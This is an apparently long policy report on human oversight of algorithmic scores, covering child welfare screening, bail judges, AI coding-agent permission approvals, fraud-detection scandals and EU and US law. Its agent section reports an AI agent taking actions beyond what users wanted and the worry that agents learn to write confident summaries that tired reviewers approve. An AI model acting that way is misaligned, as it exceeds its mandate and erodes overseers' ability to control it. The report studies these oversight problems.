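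Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, simulated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone and every high-scoring case had been investigated. This rule would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers who had the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. The gap was 7.8 points before the tool was introduced, so workers prevented a large increase in disparity, but the disparity in their own decisions changed little.

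One possible reason is that workers gave less weight to old records. A worker quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) thought a prison term from ten years ago had no bearing on the present.

Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither the tool alone nor workers using it were clearly more accurate. They first calculated that the tool alone would be right in 51.0% of cases and workers using it in 46.5%. The county then sent them corrected data and advised them to exclude different cases, and the figures became 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. The result on racial disparity hardly changed between the two analyses, so it is more reliable than either comparison of accuracy.

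Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, visited the hotline to learn how workers made these decisions. They observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors, and saw many cases like Meehl's broken leg. One family had a high score mainly because the records included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Separated parents sometimes reported each other repeatedly, which raised the score without any new danger to the child. In another case the score was low, but the caller was worried about a visiting relative whom the tool did not account for, and the workers decided to investigate.

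Most of these workers knew very little about how the tool worked, because the county had deliberately limited what it told them so that they could not adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. The workers taught themselves by betting on scores before running the tool, or by calculating a score with and without a particular relative. They learned correctly that repeated reports raise the score. But they also believed that adding people to a report raises the score, when a larger number of children lowers it. One supervisor saw a score change from 14 to 7 for no apparent reason.

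A worker who misunderstands the score can overrule it for a bad reason, so an explanation might help. One screener wanted to see the three strongest influences on each score, and several wanted to change an input and see how the score changed. Kawakami and colleagues did not test whether either feature would improve decisions.

Workers sometimes disagreed with the score without either being wrong, because the tool predicts what will happen over two years, while the workers mainly wanted to know whether the child was safe now. Similarly, a buyer who needs one urgent shipment could be right to keep a supplier with a poor long-run score.

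### Judges who override a risk score

Studies of bail judges give a much less favourable picture of human overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. In deciding whom to release before trial, the judges could by law consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scored each risk from 1 to 6 and recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for rearrest. The judges detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

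A simple comparison of misconduct rates would confuse skill with strictness, because a judge who releases only the safest defendants should see little misconduct. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 defendants in 100, the comparison is with the 80 who had the lowest scores:

difference = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate among those the algorithm would have released

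A positive difference means that the judge chose worse than the algorithm.

The second rate is hard to find because nobody knows how a detained defendant would have behaved. But the court assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so all the judges saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and their cases show how almost all of that group behaves. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate for the group against the judge's release rate, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. Repeating this for different cut-offs gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate they needed.

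About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than choosing the same number of defendants at random, though this figure is uncertain, with a standard error of 14 points. The 90% figure is firmer, since a more cautious calculation that relied less on extending the trends still put it at 87% or more.

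The estimates also imply that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. Total misconduct would still have risen, from about 13 to almost 15 of every 100 defendants, because the judges had released only 83% of them.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as their colleagues and overrode the algorithm about as often, in similar cases. The only background difference that stood out was that they were less likely to be former police officers.

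The better judges seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm left out. In a survey about setting bail, they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the other judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also put too much weight on weak evidence, such as an address in another state. After hearing a case where someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they detained more low-risk defendants, although the earlier arrest had nothing to do with them. A buyer could make the same mistake by suspending sound suppliers in the week after one fraud.

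These judges had much less information than the hotline workers. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and seldom included questions to the defendant. The report contained facts that the algorithm ignored, but the judges had not spoken to anyone who knew the case. This may partly explain why the two sets of results differ. The studies also measured different things. The judges were tested on whether they outperformed a working algorithm, while the hotline workers looked good because they did not follow a broken one.

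A recommendation can also influence a judge without making the judge better informed. In Kentucky, judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Albright (2023) found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in how often judges set lenient bail for Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. In a later version of the study, Albright reports that such recommendations made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common in marginal cases. This may be because a judge who follows a recommendation takes less blame if the defendant reoffends.

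Judges in pretrial hearings also cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025). So even if "low score" is written on every suspension, a company cannot conclude that the score was the real reason.

### People who approve the actions of AI agents

A person who answers an AI agent's permission request also makes a trust decision, although they usually see a proposed action and no score. Claude Code is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software. Users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93%.

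Most permission requests may be harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users do object when asked about a whole task, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Many avoid permission requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with them switched off.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It paid 1,053 testers to use Claude Code in a practice environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. It then gave the same commands to an automatic check, which uses an AI model to decide what to block. The published totals imply these results:

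| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The human reviewers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automatic check caught 89%. If either could have stopped a command, the two together would have caught 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone. The reviewers' catch rate also fell with repetition, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

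The testers had less reason to be careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also defending its decision to make the automatic check the default. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, but Anthropic had earlier reported that this check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. These were harder to judge than a plainly destructive command because the check had to determine what the user had agreed to.

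Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

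Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the way companies design agents makes people worse at supervising them. Agents produce plans, commands and reports faster than anyone can read them. Users must judge each request on top of their own work, so they start looking for shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, may assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

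In the longer term, people may lose the skill to judge the work because they no longer do it themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a machine takes over the routine work, its operator gets less practice but still has to step in when something rare and difficult goes wrong. Newcomers may be worse off, since they may never learn to do the work unaided.

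Mitchell and colleagues add that weak oversight could lead to even weaker oversight. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people approve quickly. Later reviewers would then find mistakes even harder to see.

Their paper argues from other people's research, some of it only distantly related to the question. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is weak evidence of whether a buyer can still recognise a false complaint. The decline among Anthropic's testers is more relevant, but it happened within a single session. That is fatigue, which a break might cure, whereas a lost skill has to be learned again.

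Hotline workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to, which hints at a longer-term change. They said this was because they had got used to the tool and had given up hope that their objections would improve it. Reviewers who stop objecting get less practice at working out when to object, though neither reason shows that these workers had become worse at judging cases.

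Mitchell and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that people may adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only offers results to read, while an agent asks people to authorise actions in the middle of a plan, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second is that better explanations and logs might solve the problem. They reply that tired people may not read these closely, and that a wrong explanation can mislead. The third is that better-trained AI might make oversight unnecessary. They reply that such training often depends on people's ratings, which become less reliable as the people become less attentive.

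Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies that a company could use. Buyers could regularly decide some cases without the score, take breaks, and rotate between tasks. The company could put known errors into the queue and give buyers who miss them a rest or more training. It should also avoid choosing reviewers who benefit from approving. Mitchell and colleagues do not test these remedies, and they warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Buyers may also try to satisfy the measures without reviewing carefully. For example, if the company checks how long they keep each file open, they may leave files open without reading them.

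### Whether human approval can scale

Mitchell and colleagues consider human oversight essential because agents can take damaging or irreversible actions, and no test can cover every sequence of actions in advance. Anthropic argues against asking developers about each action because they face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, usually in the middle of other work. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article by a security practitioner, concludes from the 93% approval rate that the human check is not working as intended.

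Both positions can be right, because a person may be necessary for a few decisions but no use when there are a thousand to review. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Someone who reviews them all has to stay alert through 999 harmless ones to catch it. Now suppose an automatic check blocks 89% of dangerous requests and 0.4% of harmless ones, and a person reviews only the blocked requests. That person sees about five requests in every 1,000, roughly one of them dangerous. The two rates come from different tests, so this only illustrates how much easier the reviewer's job could become.

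The reviewer never sees the dangerous requests that the automatic check allows, so severe risks need a separate trigger for review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* relies on the automatic check for all his own coding but reviews work that touches other teams.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest similar arrangements, including limits on what an agent may do without permission, automatic checks of anything that needs no judgement, and review of related actions as a group. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many decisions should reach a person and how much help that person needs. Volume is a much smaller problem for a company with a few dozen suspensions a month than for a programmer with hundreds of requests a day. Purchasing departments could also face high volumes under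 specifications that would have people judge AI agents by score.

### What the better outcomes had in common

The hotline workers and the better judges used information that was missing from the score or wrong in it. Someone who sees only the score and a summary of its inputs has little basis for correcting it. Studying the evidence before seeing the score can also help. In the county studied in *Better Together?*, a team heard the whole allegation read aloud before anyone consulted the score, then discussed the case until they agreed.

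Reviewers can make little use of information if they don't have time to examine it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the hotline workers had time to look through the records. In another study of child welfare, *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), 16 of 20 participants said they could not use their algorithms as intended because of constraints such as heavy caseloads. One assessment, due every six months, required them to interview foster parents, relatives and teachers, but they had time to speak only to the foster parents. The assessment would still look complete on a screen, so a company should check how its reviewers gather evidence before relying on their judgement.

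Reviewers also need real authority to disagree. Allegheny County's human services department states that call screeners always have discretion over how to use the score (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). But in the interviews, workers described monthly meetings about how often they overrode mandatory flags. They did not know whether overrides were limited, and some said they had investigated families against their own judgement to avoid exceeding a possible limit. They also had to justify each override in writing, and felt that the replies mostly explained why the score was right. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection* gives a more favourable account, in which agency leadership and human-centred design contributed to the tool's success. Good leadership at the launch would not rule out pressure on staff years later.

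A company needs to monitor overrides, since most of the judges' overrides made things worse. But limiting the number of overrides would discourage good ones as well as bad ones. It would be better to review a sample of overrides and a sample of cases in which the buyer agreed with the score, and look at what happened afterwards.

Practice is the hardest condition to maintain. The workers in the first hotline study had learned to judge cases before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether later recruits would do as well. By the time of the interviews, at least four of the nine call screeners had never done the job without it. None of the later studies compares workers who started before the tool with those who started after. A company can reduce the risk by having new buyers judge closed cases from the file alone and then telling them how each supplier turned out.

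These four conditions come from comparing a few workplaces that differed in many ways, so they are reasonable precautions but haven't been shown to cause good decisions. They are also not enough to ensure good decisions. All 62 judges could see the same kind of report and override the algorithm, but only about one in ten did better than it.

Judges who were better at overriding the algorithm tended to stay better. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge whose predicted misconduct rate was one point worse relative to the algorithm in the first half was about 0.7 points worse in the second. A company could therefore look for its own best reviewers by assigning files to buyers at random and comparing each buyer's decisions with those based on the score alone, at the same suspension rate. It would also have to keep some low-scoring suppliers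 to see how they perform. With only a few dozen cases per buyer, luck would hide most differences in skill, so a small company would do better to compare groups of buyers or ways of working.

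## Court rulings, inquiries and laws on automated scoring

Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands each used a calculation to decide who had wrongly received public money, and later had to compensate people they had wrongly accused. In Michigan and Australia, software usually issued the accusation before anyone had reviewed the case. Dutch officials did review cases, but the risk scores they saw came without reasons. Courts and legislators have since set rules on when a human must be involved and what those scored must be told.

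### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's MiDAS system processed claims for unemployment benefits. Bridge Michigan describes it as designed to find fraud and to run without human oversight. Its most damaging fault was that it spread a claimant's earnings evenly over the whole quarter. Suppose someone earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks. Averaging gives $600 for every week of the quarter, so the claimant seems to have hidden $4,200 of earnings while on benefits.

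Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that the state had re-examined some of them and found 93% of those wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported a lower reversal rate in a later review, in which staff had so far checked 14,454 of 28,000 cases and overturned 6,872 (47.5%). Both figures cover only the cases reviewed, so neither is an error rate for the whole system, but both are far too high for findings of fraud.

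Averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in the later review, or about 4,900 cases, a third of all those checked. The agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages. Employers were often slow to supply one, so a few of the reversed cases may have involved real overpayments that nobody could prove.

A reviewer could have caught this error, but only if the explanation showed how the earnings were calculated. "We divided the quarter's wages by 13" would have given the reviewer a reason to ask the employer when the person stopped work, whereas "Unreported earnings of $4,200" would have sounded like evidence. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency had not given claimants proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

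Michigan's unemployment agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. The agency said in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same mistake by averaging income over a whole year. It compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records, and often divided the annual figure evenly between fortnights to calculate a debt. A student who worked from July to December and claimed benefit from January would seem to have been earning while on benefit. Students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, as an expert who reported to the later inquiry explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

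The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme's use of income averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019.

Reviewers repeatedly caught the error in Robodebt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases, but the scheme continued. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, not people who had paid because they assumed the government's arithmetic was right. Public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt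 Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, but the government kept raising debts on averaged income alone for almost three more years.

A reviewer with authority over one case may be unable to correct a bad rule. Among its 57 recommendations, the robodebt commission proposed a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*.

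### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being wrong or fraudulent. An official manually checked the riskiest applications. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official received no information about why an application had scored highly.

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch data protection authority found the administration's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it €2.75 million in December 2021. A parliamentary committee had concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021. The affair affected tens of thousands of parents, and the state offered those it recognised as victims at least €30,000 each.

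An official who knew that citizenship had raised a score could have objected to it, but officials used the score only to choose whom to check. The worst harm came afterwards, from a strict reading of the law. Under that reading, a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit. A reviewer with a perfect explanation of the score would still have applied that rule. The rule lasted until October 2019, when the country's highest administrative court changed its interpretation of the law and allowed the administration to reduce the amount it reclaimed.

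### SCHUFA: when producing a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A credit bureau might think Article 22 does not apply to it, since the bureau only supplies a score and the bank decides.

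SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, made that argument after a woman was refused a loan and asked how it had calculated her score. It told her the score and how scoring works in general, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. A German court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in December 2023.

The Court examined the three conditions in Article 22. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability of repayment. The processing was plainly automated. The effect was significant because, according to the German court, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. Producing the score was therefore an automated decision in its own right, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note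 by the law firm Arthur Cox, treats "draws strongly" as the core of the ruling.

The Court's main practical reason was that SCHUFA's reading would leave a gap in protection. Under that reading, only the bank makes a decision, so the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank doesn't know how the bureau calculated the score. The bureau does know, but it would have no obligations to her under Article 22.

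The ruling does not ban credit scores, but a bureau may itself need one of the grounds on which Article 22 allows automated decisions. The decision must be necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent.

The Court did not set a percentage for "strongly". A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low scorers clearly meets the test, while one that refuses 60 might not. The test concerns the score's influence on outcomes, so a high rate of agreement with the score would not prove that officers hadn't thought about the cases. A regulator who wanted to know whether they were exercising judgement would have to look at how they worked.

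### Dun & Bradstreet: what an explanation must convey

In the next case, an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that Article 15 of the GDPR requires, but it was unclear what the company had to hand over.

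In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not satisfy this, because few people could make sense of it, and neither would describing every step. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough.

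Suppliers who are sole traders have rights under the GDPR. For one of them, a sufficient explanation might be that disputes influenced the score of 76 the most and that a disputes rating of 68 would have raised it to 80. The formula with its three weights would be a more complete explanation but less useful to most suppliers.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. The fluent, plausible text that blamed the fall in the supplier's score on invented late deliveries would not meet it, and neither would a standard paragraph about how the company generally assesses suppliers. It is less clear whether the company would have to mention that it changed the weights in June, because the case was about the reasons for a result and the Court did not discuss why a score had moved between two dates.

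Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The Court ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the secret against the person's rights and decides how much she may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as a procedure behind closed doors.

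National law cannot decide in advance whether protecting a business secret outweighs a person's right of access. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that an Austrian provision generally excluded access wherever it would endanger a business secret, and that the Court found such a blanket rule incompatible with the GDPR. A company therefore cannot refuse access simply by claiming confidentiality. But a person who wants more than the company offers may have to go to court, and few people will do that over a €10 phone contract.

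### Uber and Ola: when human involvement is only symbolic

Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it by having an employee click "confirm". In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on whether this works, in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers for alleged fraud. It argued that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that a team of specialists then investigated and decided. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than symbolic. Among other things, Uber had not made clear what qualifications the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deciding.

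Uber had to show that its staff had influenced the decisions, and naming a team was not enough. The company in the supplier example would need records of who decided, what the buyer considered besides the score, whether anyone asked the supplier for its account, and whether the buyer could have decided differently. A buyer who had to clear thirty files in an afternoon would probably leave too little evidence of this, as Uber did.

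In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to give drivers information about the scores it kept on them, including a fraud probability score. It also rejected much of Uber's trade secrets argument because Uber had not shown why its secrets should outweigh the interests of people who had lost their work. The drivers did not get their explanations quickly after winning. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply in the cases of two drivers.

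These rulings remove only some of the incentive to hire a token reviewer. When a human is really involved in a decision, Article 22 does not apply, and the person loses the right to contest the decision under that article and the right to learn about its logic under Article 15. A company with careful reviewers may therefore have to explain less to the person it scores than a company with no reviewers.

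### The duties in December 2026

| Law | Human review | Explanation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | On request, after most permitted automated decisions | Meaningful information about the logic | In force; reform under negotiation |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 | People must be able to oversee and override high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | For credit scoring, effective from 2 December 2027 |
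| EU Platform Work Directive | A person must decide on suspensions | Written reasons | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | On request, after significant automated decisions | Information about the decision | In force |
| US credit law | None | Specific main reasons | In force |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the provision would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft by the member states early this year seems to have dropped that change, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. The member states agreed their final position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Parliament should have its own position in February, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*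 (2026). It will then negotiate with the member states, and the existing Article 22 applies until they finish.

**The AI Act** regulates some uses of AI as high-risk, including scoring individuals' credit but not detecting financial fraud. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

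The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that relied on a high-risk system and seriously affected them. The amendment did not give it a new date, so its status is confusing, but a person refused a loan today can't use it. The Commission explained in slides for the member states, published in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that Article 86 may already formally apply but has no practical effect, because no system counts as high-risk until the rules that define the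 term apply.

Even after December 2027, many people may be unable to use Article 86. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act will cover a high-risk system already in use by then only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. Under these rules, a bank that installs a scoring model in November 2027 and does not change it could avoid Article 86 for years. It is uncertain whether new weights, like those in the supplier example, would count as a significant change. If they do, companies will have a reason to keep old models.

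AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right to an explanation under Article 86 may have limited effect alongside the GDPR, and the European Commission's *Article 86* confirms that it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Its clear advantage is that it covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, including those made by a person who had seen the score. Someone whose case was carefully reviewed by a human would therefore get an explanation under Article 86 that the GDPR might not give them.

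**The Platform Work Directive** is the strictest of these laws about who makes decisions. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate their accounts. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. Its reviewers must have the competence and authority to override the system, and it may not punish them for doing so. That protection might have reassured the Allegheny workers who worried about exceeding a limit on overrides.

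The deadline for member states to write the directive into national law passed three days ago, on 2 December 2026, so a driver's protection still depends on the country.

**The United Kingdom**, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Its 2025 Act, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, replaced the old Article 22 and generally lets organisations make significant decisions about people automatically. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and ask for human intervention. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so the question the Amsterdam court answered, whether human involvement was meaningful, is now a statutory test.

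**In the United States**, a lender may refuse a credit application without human review, but it must say why. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require the lender to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application and to give the specific main reasons or offer to supply them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account or worsens its terms, so some notices explain the consequences of a changed score. The methods lenders use to pick the reasons can rank different reasons first.

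The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, stated in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that a lender can't use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse for not giving specific reasons, and can't select the closest item on a sample form if that was not the real reason. Circulars are guidance, which an agency can withdraw, but the requirement to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation and applies regardless of how actively the Bureau enforces it.

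Most of this would not help the supplier we have been following, because it is a company. The GDPR and the Platform Work Directive protect individuals, and rating suppliers isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list. The supplier would have to rely on its contract. Marketplace sellers in the EU have more protection, because a 2019 regulation requires online platforms to give businesses a statement of reasons when suspending them. The Commission has proposed repealing that regulation.

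### Three purposes of an explanation

These laws use the word "explanation" for texts with different purposes. Article 14 of the AI Act is meant to help a reviewer judge the output. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling is meant to help the scored party contest the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, demands the same of Article 86. The records that companies must keep under the AI Act are mainly for someone who checks the system as a whole.

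For the supplier whose score fell from 89 to 76, the three readers would need different things:

| Reader | What the reader has to work out | What the text should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Should we suspend this supplier? | The disputed orders, who complained, what is unusual about the case, and how doubtful the score is |
| Supplier | Is this wrong, and what can we do about it? | The facts held against it, the rating that would restore it, and how and by when to appeal |
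| Auditor | Does the system treat suppliers properly? | Both versions of the model, the inputs on both dates, the buyer's notes, and the same for every other supplier |

A company that sends everybody the same text must decide whether to name the customers who complained. The buyer needs the names because the complaints may come from a competitor. The supplier may have no right to the names and could use them to put pressure on the customers. If the company removes the names, the buyer loses the most useful fact in the file.

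The recovery advice "A punctuality rating of 100 would bring your score to 80" is true and gives the supplier something to work on, but it doesn't help the buyer judge whether the disputes are genuine. More exact advice also makes it easier for a supplier to pass the threshold without becoming more reliable, for instance by delivering punctually while the disputes continue.

An auditor cannot find a pattern from the explanation of a single score. Say the company suspended 60 suppliers in June, and 25 of them would have scored 80 or more under the old model. All 25 could have received accurate letters, as this supplier did, without knowing about the others. Somebody has to compare the files to discover that the new weights caused a wave of suspensions. An auditor also needs exact numbers and version histories, which would overwhelm the buyer and mean little to most suppliers.

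The company can write three texts from one record. Their facts then have to match, and a program can check that they do. If the buyer's screen lists the new model as a cause of the fall in score but the supplier's letter lists only disputes, the supplier is contesting the decision on incomplete reasons. With the full reasons, the supplier could argue that its record was acceptable in March under the old weights, which may be why a company would prefer to leave the new model out of the letter.

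Giving the scored party an explanation can be useful even if it does not change the buyer's decision. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0*, a manual on an Austrian ministry's website, states that an explanation is often necessary for claiming compensation or going to court. The experiments on whether explanations make reviewers more accurate therefore provide little evidence about whether the law should require explanations for the people being scored.

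### Does a duty of review protect a bad system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He draws on empirical evidence that people mostly can't do what these policies require, which is to spot and correct an algorithm's errors. If the safeguard doesn't work, he argues, it creates a false sense of security, and governments can use it to justify systems they should never have adopted. When something goes wrong, the blame then falls on the employee who approved the decision rather than on those who bought the system.

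The Dutch case fits this worry fairly well. A person reviewed the scores but was given no reasons for them, so the process must have looked more responsible than it was. The judges who did worse than the algorithm they overrode also support the first point, though the hotline workers who disregarded many of an algorithm's false alarms count against it.

One reply is that people would be worse off without review. If Australia had abolished appeals to the tribunal, the recipients who won there would have paid debts they did not owe. I think this reply is correct but incomplete.

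But it is an argument for keeping review where a system already exists, and it doesn't address Green's complaint that the promise of review helps such systems get approved.

Green's proposal addresses that complaint more directly. It would require a public body, before adopting an algorithm, to show that using one is appropriate and to provide test evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The burden of proof would then be on the organisation, as it was on Uber in Amsterdam. If a company's buyers catch almost none of the wrong scores in such a test, the company should not tell its suppliers that human review protects them.

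Another reply is that reviewers can expose a bad system, because each reversal is evidence about the rule behind it. Robodebt is a counterexample, since the tribunal's reversals accumulated but nobody was obliged to act on them, and the scheme continued. An organisation can set that obligation in advance. It could record the reason for each reversal and automatically suspend a rule when the same reason appears in more than, say, one in twenty reviewed cases. The rule would stay suspended until someone outside the team that runs the system had examined it. In Michigan's later review, wage averaging alone accounted for about one case in three.
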